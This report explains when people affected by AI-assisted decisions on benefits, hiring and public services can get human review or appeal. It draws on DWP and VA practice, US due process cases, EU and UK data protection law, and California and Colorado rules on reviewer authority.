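# Human appeal and reviewer authority in AI-assisted decisions on benefits, hiring and public services

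## How AI enters these decisions and where a person can step in

Public agencies and employers now use software in many of their decisions about who receives a benefit, whose payments stop and which applicants get an interview. A decision is AI-assisted if a system's score, ranking, flag or recommendation plays a part in it, no matter who signs it. The deployer is the agency, employer or company that uses the system to decide about people, and is often a different organisation from the developer that built it. Deployers commonly promise human review, meaning that a person examines the case before or after the decision takes effect.

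The promise matters most for adverse decisions, which deny, end or reduce a benefit, a job opportunity or a service. Someone who receives an adverse decision can often appeal, which means asking for it to be re-examined and possibly changed. Appeals existed long before AI because officials make mistakes too. The *Report on Accounts* (2026) from the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives estimates of £1.1 billion in overpaid and £1.2 billion in underpaid British benefits due to official error in 2025-26. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, report that nearly half of US food assistance denials in 2022 either came from a wrong human decision or lacked proper notice. A fair test of any system therefore has to compare it with how benefits offices actually perform.

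### What the software does

Some AI systems select the cases that a person will examine. Others give each case a score or rank, or recommend an outcome that a person can accept or reject. A few decide the outcome, which goes out without anyone looking at it. One tool often does several of these jobs, for instance by scoring every case and then selecting those above a threshold.

Agencies can also use AI to select cases for help. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the country's benefits, uses a model to find child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down so that caseworkers can step in early. DWP estimates that this keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*.

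Martin and colleagues set out a finer scale for the use of AI in a single US unemployment claim. At the harmless end, software turns scanned forms into text. Further along, it summarises documents, checks draft decisions for errors, groups similar cases, flags suspected fraud and drafts a preliminary decision for a human adjudicator. At the far end, it adjudicates the claim alone. They use the scale to criticise rules that apply the same safeguards to every use with a "meaningful influence" on the outcome, because nobody can say where on the scale that influence begins. The objection is good, but a tool's position also depends on what people do with its output. They place fraud flags close to full automation, but they mean flags that nobody investigates, and the same flag does far less damage if someone then checks the facts.

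A decision with no meaningful human involvement is solely automated, even if a person signed it or clicked to confirm it. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), an operator who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has in effect left the decision to the machine. In hiring, a tool may score or rank applicants before a recruiter reads anything, which can narrow the choice that formally remains with the recruiter.

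### One claim, from data to tribunal

Universal Credit is the main UK benefit for working-age people with low incomes. As IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* explains, people with more than £16,000 in savings generally cannot receive it, and savings between £6,000 and £16,000 can reduce the payment. Suppose a claimant and her brother share an account that holds £17,000, and half the money is his. Her share is £8,500, so her payment should be reduced but not stopped.

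The case begins with data about the claimant, including what she declared, what other agencies hold about her, and perhaps a balance from her bank. The balance is correct. A rule or a model then marks her claim for examination, but her entitlement has not changed yet.

A caseworker then checks the claim. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes this step in Targeted Case Review, DWP's programme for rechecking existing Universal Credit claims. An agent reviews the claim, requests evidence through the claimant's online account, reads it and interviews the claimant by telephone. The claimant has two weeks to send the evidence, and DWP may suspend her payments if she misses the deadline. If the agent asks whose money is in the account, the problem will probably be resolved at this stage.

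Suppose nobody asks, and DWP treats the whole £17,000 as hers, ends the claim and notifies her. She now needs to work out what the department decided, on what facts, and how to challenge it. The Child Poverty Action Group's *You reap what you code* (2023) found several design choices in Universal Credit's digital service that prevent claimants from understanding decisions and their right to appeal them. She may also never learn that a model was involved. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded that people often do not know when AI affects them.

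Her request for review goes first to DWP, in a step called "mandatory reconsideration". An official reviews the decision, this time with her explanation and the bank records showing her brother's deposits, and issues a second decision that confirms or changes the original. If DWP upholds the original decision, she can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of the department and can replace DWP's decision with its own. Other countries and programmes use hearing officers or ordinary courts for this last stage, but the order is much the same.

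### Before the decision and after it

A person can therefore step in at two places, and the work is different in each.

The European Data Protection Supervisor regards oversight of a running system as the most consequential kind, because the operator can still intervene before an output takes effect. A good caseworker spares claimants the loss altogether, including those who would never have appealed. But at this point the claimant may not know that the joint account is the issue, so the caseworker may never learn the one fact that would save the claim.

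After the decision, a claimant has something specific to challenge. The person handling her appeal sees a particular dispute, her evidence and, if the notice was adequate, the department's reasons. But appeals correct only the cases that people bring. The overturn rate, which is the share of decided appeals in which the original decision changes in the person's favour, leaves out everyone who gave up. The claimant also goes without the money while she waits, unless she has a stay, which keeps the adverse decision from taking effect during the review.

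DWP's longest-running model of this sort is an example of review before the decision. Since May 2022, the department has used it to score requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments that new claimants later repay. Requests that score above the threshold go to a caseworker, and payment waits until the caseworker responds. The system can approve other requests automatically, but a person reviews any request that might be refused. The National Audit Office reports that the median delay for flagged requests was one day.

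The design also tries to reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. DWP removes the risk score, mixes flagged requests with a control group, and does not tell caseworkers which referrals came from the model, so they have no score to defer to. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports, citing a DWP letter, that agents rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years. In those cases the agents agreed with the model, so measuring overrides, where the reviewer departs from the system's output, would also require the number of flagged requests that agents approved.

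### Deciding a case and passing it on

A person assigned to a case may not have the power to change its outcome. Decision authority is the power to do so without approval from the system or a superior. Escalation passes the case to another person or level but does not itself change the outcome.

For Targeted Case Review, DWP hired the outsourcing company TP, formerly Teleperformance, to supply extra agents, about 2,600 of them by January 2025. A TP agent can read a claimant's bank records, interview her and be convinced that half the money belongs to her brother, but cannot decide her entitlement. The National Audit Office notes that outsourced agents must refer any such case to DWP staff, because they have no authority to make decisions on the minister's behalf. The DWP staff who receive these cases do have that authority.

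### Two agencies now

DWP is now testing a machine learning model to choose claims for Targeted Case Review. Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024) reproduces a December 2024 answer in which a minister, Andrew Western, told Parliament that the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring for this purpose. In October 2025 the auditors still described selection by simple business rules or at random. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported the trial in November 2026. DWP says the model only helps to prioritise cases, staff will always make the decisions, and some selection criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system.

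Agents completed about 1.15 million reviews in the three years to March 2025. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of the programme, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) expect it to reach millions of claimants in the coming years. In 2024-25 only 20% of reviews found an incorrect claim, while DWP had expected 24%. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the trial, puts the figure at 21%. On either figure, about four in five people went through the evidence request and the interview with nothing wrong in their claim.

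That number is the best argument for the model, because if it chose better than the present rules, fewer people would go through a pointless review. DWP's model for advances found fraud about three times as effectively as a random sample. The worry is who bears the remaining mistakes. DWP's own assessment of the advances model, published in July 2025, found that claimants aged 45 and over and non-UK nationals were referred at rates out of line with the fraud that caseworkers then confirmed. The National Audit Office points out that people in groups referred too often have the extra burden of finding evidence, even when the caseworker then approves their request. The Administrative Fairness Lab says earlier DWP tools also flagged disabled people disproportionately. The 2025 assessment could not test the advances model for this, because too few flagged claimants had answered the equality questionnaire.

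The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gives an assurance that staff decide on payments, but this does not cover the choice of whom to review. Being selected has its own consequences, starting with the two-week deadline. The department's *DWP blocks 1 billion in incorrect payments* describes claim reviews as a way to detect unreported changes, separate from fraud investigations, which may reassure some claimants. But a person who objects to being selected has no entitlement decision to appeal at that stage.

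At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), AI helps with an earlier part of the work. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that 80% of the 600,000 pending benefit claims were stuck in evidence gathering. Robert Orifici, the department's acting deputy chief information officer, told a House subcommittee that AI could help staff make faster and better decisions, and that a trained employee decides every disability claim. Members of Congress doubted that human checks would remain reliable, partly because the VA has lost claims examiners.

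Much of the work of gathering evidence is clerical, but it affects decisions because an examiner can only weigh what is in the file. The examiner can see a bad recommendation and disagree with it, but nothing in the file shows that a medical record is missing. The VA's inspector general found 8,000 automated decisions or letters that left out findings in the veteran's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely. They show how an automated step can influence a case without deciding it, though they came from the pension and fiduciary service and so do not measure the accuracy of the disability tools.

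### Failures that involved little or no AI

Several of the best-known failures in this field involved fairly simple systems. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread a person's annual income evenly across fortnights, compared the average with what the person had reported, and treated the gap as a debt. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual adjusted pupils' grades with a formula that used their schools' past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Michigan's unemployment agency falsely accused thousands of people of fraud, some of whom reported fines as high as $100,000. Martin and colleagues call that system AI-driven, though much of what it did was compare records and apply fixed rules.

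These cases are relevant to AI because an agency treated a calculation as a finding about a person, who then had to disprove it. A learned model's output can be used in the same way, although the error rates of those systems are not evidence of how often a modern model errs. An official can read a fixed rule and compare it with the law. For example, dividing annual income by 26 plainly does not show what someone earned in a given fortnight. A learned score is harder to review in this respect, because the reasons behind it may be difficult to state at all.

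Rules and AI are hard to separate. DWP scans the messages that Universal Credit claimants send through their online journals for signs of urgent risk. According to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025), the tool searches for set words and phrases, weights them to estimate the probability that a message is urgent, and flags the message if that probability is above a threshold. The tool is therefore both a word search and a predictive model that staff can retrain.

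Older methods remain in use alongside AI. In October 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) issued its first notice requiring banks to check accounts that receive certain benefits against eligibility criteria, such as the savings limit. The department's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* states that a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing". IBTimes UK notes that banks may report joint accounts and their balances. The claimant with £17,000 in a shared account could therefore come under review without any use of AI, and someone at DWP would still have to ask her whose money it was.

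## When a person is entitled to a human review

A claimant's right to a human review depends on where they live and how the agency reached its decision. The US Constitution protects people who are about to lose a benefit, whether a clerk or a computer decided to take it away. Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives a right to human intervention only if no person played a meaningful part in the decision. Colorado's new act applies if a system's output influenced the decision, even if a person made the final choice.

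### Losing a benefit

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged the way the city stopped welfare payments. A caseworker discussed any doubts about eligibility with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree that payments should stop. The recipient then had seven days' notice and could send a written statement to a more senior official, but could get a full hearing only after the money had stopped. The US Supreme Court held that this breached the Due Process Clause, which bars states from taking a person's property without a fair procedure. The Court reasoned that welfare is a form of property for people who qualify for it under the law, and that someone who loses it by mistake may have nothing to live on while proving the mistake. It therefore required a hearing before payments stopped, where the recipient could speak, produce evidence and question opposing witnesses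 in front of someone who had not made the original decision.

The Court declined to extend this to disability benefits in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency had sent George Eldridge a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him in writing that it thought his disability had ended. He replied in writing and lost the benefit. He could have a hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won, and the Court held this was enough. It weighed the person's interest in the benefit, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure together with the probable value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost. Disability benefits do not depend on poverty, and the evidence consists mostly of medical reports, so the Court thought an oral hearing beforehand would be less valuable. The Court had no settled measure of error. The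 reversal rates the parties cited ranged from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of the reconsidered decisions that people appealed.

Suppose the claimant with the shared account receives means-tested cash aid from a US state, and the state's computer match counts the whole $17,000 as hers. *Goldberg* already entitles her to a hearing before the payments stop, and the three factors support the same result. She qualifies because she is poor, so her interest is about as strong as it can be. The match shows the balance but not who owns it, and asking her one question would remove most of the risk of error. Against this, the state has to pay a hearing officer and continue her aid in the meantime, and it may never recover that money if she loses.

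A very accurate model could change this calculation for other benefits. In *Mathews* the Court judged a procedure by its errors across the general run of cases, not by the rare exceptions, so an agency could argue that its model seldom errs and that an earlier hearing would add little. That argument is serious if the agency has measured the error rate. But even if the average rate is low, the rate can be high among people with joint accounts, who are the people a hearing would help.

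The Due Process Clause binds only governments, so it does not protect a job applicant rejected by a private employer's software. Its protection is also less certain for people applying for a benefit than for people who already have one. The Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants have a property interest in the benefit, although several lower courts have held that they do. The clause does not apply when an agency only selects a claim for checking, because the agency has not yet taken anything away.

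### Decisions in which no person took part

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is contract or consent, Article 22 guarantees the person the right to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, as would usually be the case for public benefits, that law must provide the safeguards, so a benefits claimant's protection can vary between countries.

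Because the rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a bank could try to avoid it by buying a score from a credit agency, having an employee sign the refusal, and claiming that a person decided. The agency could claim that it had only calculated a number. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this problem in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. A German woman had been refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter, perform or end a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, the person would lack legal protection, because the bank would not know how the score was calculated and the agency would formally have decided nothing.

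Under the ruling, the right to human review depends on how closely decision-makers follow the score in practice. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost every case. By the same logic, a fraud score that caseworkers nearly always follow could count as the decision, while one they often reject after looking at the evidence probably would not. The Court gave no percentage, so many cases between these two remain unclear.

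In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the explanation that an organisation could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The change would have removed one of the main obstacles to automating credit refusals, though people would have kept the right to ask for human intervention afterwards. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that the Council's draft no longer included the change by March. The draft is only a negotiating position, and Article 22 keeps its original wording until the Council and the European Parliament agree to change it.

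The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits or filter job applications. Deployers will have to assign competent people to oversee these systems, even where a person makes the final decision. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Pala (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include most benefits and recruitment tools. The date for AI inside regulated products is now 2 August 2028. Even after the duties take effect, the act will not give people a general right to a review of decisions about them. They can ask for an explanation, but they will still depend on Article 22 or national law for a review.

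The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026:

- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the result.
- Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.
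- Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant solely automated decision, including human intervention and a way to contest the result.
- Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does and does not count as meaningful human involvement.

British organisations can automate many more decisions than before, as long as they offer a human review afterwards. A minister could widen or narrow the right to that review without a new act of Parliament.

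If DWP's staff make the decisions, as the department says, Articles 22A to 22D do not apply to the Universal Credit claimant. She does not need them, because she can ask for mandatory reconsideration and then appeal to the tribunal however DWP reached its decision. Since 1998 British law has allowed a computer to make benefit decisions in the minister's name, and the same appeal rights apply to those decisions. People who have no such route, above all job applicants, depend more on data protection law.

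### California and Colorado

The US states of California and Colorado start to apply their own rules on 1 January 2027. California's are regulations under its consumer privacy act, and Colorado's come from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. The difference between them is easiest to see in a hiring decision. An August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives an example in which an employer uses software to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interview.

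California's rules apply only if the software "substantially replaces" human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that this means using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement, and that involvement counts only if the person understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision. If a recruiter does all of this for every applicant, the rules do not apply, and the 77 rejected applicants have no rights under them. If she opens only the top 20 files, the employer would have a hard time showing any human involvement in rejecting the 67 applicants whose files she did not open.

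A recruiter's involvement does not exempt a decision from Colorado's AI law. Under the law, software "materially influences" a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) concludes that there is no general exception for decisions that a human reviews.

The state's implementing rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, make this stricter. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes a rule that presumes material influence if the software produces a score or recommendation about a person and the employer looks at it before or while deciding. In the rules' example, a hiring manager who reads work samples and interviews every candidate still triggers the presumption by looking at the scores. She can probably rebut it with evidence of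 her own review, but a manager who just hires the top name on the list cannot. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) adds that software can also influence a decision by narrowing what the decision-maker sees, which would cover the recruiter who opens only 20 files.

Under California's approach, as under the GDPR's, an employer that involves a competent person before the decision removes the applicant's right to a human review afterward. This avoids the cost of a second review, which may add little if the first was thorough. But the first reviewer works without the applicant's reply. If the file omits a qualification or includes someone else's record, even a careful recruiter can reject her because of an error she could have quickly corrected. Colorado's test handles that problem better, but it applies to a very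 large number of decisions.

Where California's rules apply, the business must let people opt out of the automated process or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. There is a large exception for hiring. According to Zweifel-Keegan, an employer need not offer either if it uses the software solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An applicant who wants to dispute that the software works may therefore have no appeal in which to do so.

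The California rules also apply only to businesses that meet at least one of these thresholds: about $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. A small employer that meets none of them owes its applicants nothing under these rules, even if it uses the same screening software as a large employer. Colorado has no size threshold and covers nonprofits.

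### How Colorado's act shrank

Colorado passed its first AI act in 2024 but never put it into effect. That act applied to AI that was a "substantial factor" in a decision. Mondaq's *Understanding The Colorado AI Act* explains that this meant the output assisted the decision and could alter it. The 2026 act applies only if the output actually affects the outcome. But Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* points out that the new act covers a broader range of technology, including many kinds of computation that people wouldn't normally call AI.

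The bigger change is to companies' duties. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists those removed: reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, a risk management programme, yearly impact assessments, and reports of discrimination to the attorney general. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation, objects to the loss of these requirements and to the number of exempt industries.

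Most of the preventive duties are gone, so the remaining protection depends heavily on notices, corrections and human review. The 2024 act required an appeal with human review where "technically feasible", unless an appeal would not serve the person's interests. The 2026 act instead requires an opportunity for review "to the extent commercially reasonable", which makes the company's costs relevant.

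The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that a company refusing a review on this ground must support its refusal with specific evidence. The relevant factors include the harm to the person, the cost, and whether qualified reviewers are available. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft gave examples. A landlord who refused to renew a low-income tenant's lease because of violations the tenant had been cleared of would almost certainly have to review the evidence. A shop that denied a customer a store card could stop after confirming that the software had worked properly and that the credit score was too low. The department later revised that draft, but cases at either extreme should have much the same outcome under the adopted factors. The outcome is less certain for job applicants, because missing one interview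 is a real loss but seldom a severe one, and an employer that rejects thousands of applicants can argue that reviews would be expensive.

### Decisions that Colorado leaves out

The act excludes activities related to technologies used for fraud prevention. This could be a large gap, since a suspicion of fraud is one of the most damaging results a system can produce. On a broad reading, a lender that rejects an applicant because software flagged her documents as forged owes her no review. On a narrower reading, the exclusion covers the detection of fraud but not the later decision to refuse the loan. The text also mentions controls "required under state or federal law", and it is unclear whether that condition limits the whole exclusion or only the last items in its list. A court could reasonably choose either reading.

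The act also excludes administrative routing, scheduling and customer service triage, but only if they do not materially influence access to the service. The exclusion plainly covers software that sends a billing question to the billing team, but it should not cover software that sends some loan applications to a queue where staff reject nearly everything.

A separate clause excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. The danger is harder to spot with these tools, because a summary with no score or recommendation could still lead a lender to deny a loan by leaving out facts in the applicant's favour. Automated letters at the US Department of Veterans Affairs left out such facts about veterans.

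The act treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's separate insurance rules on algorithms, and it exempts most healthcare organisations except as employers. The text is less clear about job applicants. Littler reads it as excluding independent contractors and anyone who does not live in Colorado. The exclusion of contractors seems right, because the act covers work that may create an employer-employee relationship. The exclusion of non-residents is doubtful, because the definition of a consumer also includes "any individual" whose opportunity in Colorado a company evaluates.

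### Who would enforce a refusal

If a Colorado company denies someone a review, that person cannot sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 must usually first give the company 60 days to correct the violation, if it can be corrected and is neither knowing nor repeated. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one full-time employee. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, quotes the department's plan to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber wanted something firmer, preferably a delay of at least twelve months, because a statement of policy does not bind the attorney general. Applicants, by contrast, worry that an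 ordinary refusal will not be serious enough to get the department's attention.

A lawsuit has postponed all enforcement. The AI company xAI challenged the 2024 act in April 2026, and on 27 April the federal court recorded an agreement that also covers any law that replaces it. According to Jones Walker, the attorney general will not investigate or pursue violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to request the injunction, so until 17 December if the period began on 19 November. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that the rules still need a formal opinion from the attorney general and publication, and become final 20 days after that.

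The companies' duties still begin on 1 January. But according to Jones Walker, whether the order covers a violation depends on when the violation occurs, not when the attorney general acts. If the court has not ruled by then, a company that wrongly refuses a review in January may never face enforcement under the act for that refusal. Anti-discrimination law still applies.

### Public agencies

Colorado's act covers decisions about public benefits, including eligibility and renewal, but it defines a deployer as a "person doing business in Colorado", which fits a county benefits office poorly. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the Department of Law took the position in a letter of 6 October that the act does not apply to state and local governments, although the department encourages them to follow it voluntarily. A court could disagree, but only the attorney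 general can enforce the act, so it is hard to see who would bring the case.

When a public agency hires a private contractor, that does not obviously help the claimant. Under the October draft of the rules, if one organisation runs the software for another, the one that makes the decision is still the deployer. So if a county uses a vendor's system to decide on benefits, the county is outside the act and the vendor does not owe the claimant a review. She has to rely instead on *Goldberg* and on the federal rules for programmes such as food assistance and Medicaid, which require states to offer hearings. For someone about to lose her income, the right to a hearing is better than the right to a review, because it can keep the payments going until the hearing. Even so, on the department's reading, public agencies do not have to provide the protection that Colorado's legislature promised for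 public benefits.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had a year to adopt its minimum practices, including timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The output need not be the only basis for the decision, so an employee's signature does not by itself exempt a system. The "principal basis" test probably requires AI to play a larger role in the decision than Colorado's "non-trivial factor" test does.

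The memorandum covers disability claims at the Department of Veterans Affairs but not a state's decisions on Medicaid or food assistance, even when federal money pays for the benefits. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive the minimum practices for a particular use, for example if they would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Because the memorandum is an instruction to agencies, a veteran who wants to force a review has to rely on the appeal rights in veterans' law or on the Constitution.

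## What power the reviewer must have

Most laws and guidelines on human review call for a reviewer with "authority", but the word covers several things. The claimant whose payments stopped because of the account she shares with her brother needs a reviewer with the power to change the payment. That power won't help her much if the reviewer sees only the account balance, misunderstands the computer match, works for the person who ended the claim, or has three minutes to read the file.

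European data protection authorities set out the most influential test in their joint guidelines on Article 22, which they revised in 2018. Under this test, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the "authority and competence to change the decision", and the reviewer should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the software's result does not count. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses much the same test in its AI guidance, which predates Parliament's replacement of Article 22. The ICO adds advice on training reviewers and on making it safe for them to disagree with the software.

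The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk systems between the developer and the deployer. Under Article 14, the developer must build the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires the overseer to hear from the person affected, because both are about overseeing the system.

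The Colorado General Assembly's act defines "meaningful human review" in more detail. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must consider "relevant, available primary evidence". The reviewer must also be trained for the task, know enough about the tool, and not default to its output. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law proposed rules that went further.

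| Element | EU guidelines on Article 22 | UK regulator's AI guidance | EU AI Act | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power over the outcome | Authority to change the decision | Authority to go against the recommendation | Authority, and the ability to reverse the output | Authority to make or change the decision | Authority to approve, modify or override the decision |
| Evidence | All relevant data, including what the person adds | All available input data and other factors | No rule on the person's own evidence | The output and any other relevant information | Relevant, available primary evidence |
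| Understanding of the tool | Part of "competence" | How it works and when it may be wrong | Its capacities and limits, and how to read its output | How to interpret and use its output | Its intended use, limits, inputs and main factors |
| Training | No separate rule | Yes | Yes | No separate rule | Yes; the August draft lists three subjects |
| Independence from the first decision | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | August draft: not the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate, whenever feasible |
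| Protection from pressure | No rule | No penalty for overriding | "Support" for the overseer | No rule | August draft: no steering by upper management, and protection from retaliation |
| Time for each case | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |

### Changing the outcome

A reviewer has decision authority only if their own decision takes effect. If that decision becomes a suggestion to a manager, or goes back to the team that made the first decision, the reviewer has only escalated the case, as DWP's outsourced agents must do.

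A reviewer also needs the power to modify a decision, not just to confirm or cancel it. The claimant's half of the account is £8,500, so the right result is a smaller payment. A reviewer who could only uphold the stoppage or restore the full payment would get her case wrong either way.

A reviewer with authority must still follow the rules. An official can find that half the money belongs to the brother but cannot raise the savings limit. Private companies set most of their own limits, which makes their reviewers' authority harder to judge. Suppose an employer rejects everyone whom its software scores below 70, and its reviewer may only check that the software calculated a score of 64 correctly. That review cannot help a good applicant whom the software misjudged. It probably fails California's test, because the reviewer may act only on calculation errors. Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a law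 firm's note on the rules, quotes the requirement that the reviewer can change the decision "based on their analysis" of the output and other relevant information.

### Reading the evidence and understanding the tool

Primary evidence most naturally means the underlying material, such as bank statements, references or a tenant's payment record, rather than a score or summary derived from it. Without this material, the reviewer can check only the calculation. In the claimant's case, the calculation is right, and only the bank records show the brother's deposits.

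Colorado's act, which uses the word "available", does not plainly oblige a reviewer to look for documents that nobody has sent. The August draft would have partly addressed this by requiring companies to let people explain their objection, identify the information they dispute and attach evidence when they request the review. It would also have required reviewers to have enough training to recognise when further evidence would be valuable.

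Reviewers also need to understand the tool, because they could otherwise misread its scores. In one of the department's examples, a tenant pays a higher deposit because software gave her a risk score of 82 out of 100 for future property damage. The reviewer has to know whether this means an 82% chance of damage or a higher risk than 82% of tenants. If only a few tenants in a hundred ever cause damage, a tenant who ranks above 82% of the others is still very unlikely to cause any.

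The reviewer must get most of this knowledge from the developer. Colorado's act requires developers to give deployers the tool's known limitations and instructions for human review, but lets them withhold source code and other trade secrets. This exemption is sensible, since few reviewers could learn anything from source code. But the reviewer must know the main factors behind the output. If a developer won't supply them, a company using its tool may be unable to offer the review the act requires.

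Training can give reviewers knowledge of both the tool and the subject of the decision. The August draft listed training in accurate and objective decision-making, the information that the tool considers, and the subject of the decision, with more expertise where the consequences are worse. For example, a software specialist may not know whether a nurse's foreign qualification meets a hospital's requirements, and an experienced nurse manager may not know that the tool had few foreign qualifications in its training data. The ICO also advises organisations to teach reviewers how often the system could be wrong, and why. Experiments, rather than attendance certificates, can show whether such training makes people less likely to defer to a machine.

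### The Uber drivers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether Uber's human reviewers had really taken part in decisions to close drivers' accounts. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software detected signs of fraud, which left them unable to work on the platform. Uber argued that people had made these decisions. Members of a specialist risk team examined the signals from the software, and two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021 and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

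The appeal court disagreed, holding that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. The team worked from an office in Kraków, and the drivers could not give their side before losing their accounts. Uber had also failed to explain what qualifications and knowledge the staff had. Because the decisions counted as solely automated, Uber had to give the drivers information about how the system had made those decisions.

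On paper, Uber's process was better than many, because it had two reviewers and either could prevent a closure. It was weak in the other elements, especially competence and evidence, and the court expected Uber to prove them. That was fair, because a driver cannot know what an employee in another country read before agreeing with the software.

The ruling depended on what Uber could show. A company with the same procedure and good records of what each employee examined might have won. The ruling therefore does not establish that a remote team can never make a real decision, or that every driver must have an interview. The case was also about the drivers' right to information, so the court did not have to decide who had committed fraud.

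### Independence, pressure and time

Someone who reviews their own decision has already weighed the evidence and has a reason not to find a mistake. A subordinate who overturns a superior's decision has to tell the superior they were wrong. The August draft therefore excluded both from reviewing a case "whenever feasible", so a company with only one hiring manager could presumably still ask that manager to review their own decision.

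The other texts have no such rule, perhaps partly because the review rights in the GDPR and California's rules apply to decisions that usually have no earlier human decision-maker for the reviewer to be independent of. In Colorado, by contrast, the applicant may be challenging a manager's own judgement. But the reviewer of a fully automated decision may belong to the team that bought the software and promised savings from it, and none of the texts deals with that directly.

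A reviewer can also be formally independent but afraid to disagree. Under the August draft, a reviewer had "meaningful authority" only if upper management did not steer the decision and the company protected the reviewer from retaliation. Read literally, the first condition covers senior managers but not a team leader who discourages overrides, though the protection from retaliation is broader. The ICO makes a similar point in its guidance and adds that policies and training alone cannot give reviewers the confidence to override.

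An employer still has to supervise its reviewers, since some will be careless and two reviewers may treat identical cases differently. The October draft set a useful limit on this supervision when it allowed companies to use outside reviewers. According to Mondaq, the company would remain accountable, but the contract would have to protect individual decisions from its influence, and it could supervise only the outside firm's administration and performance, not particular outcomes. Outside review would help small employers that have nobody independent on their staff, but some pressure would remain, because a review firm that often finds against its client may worry about losing the contract.

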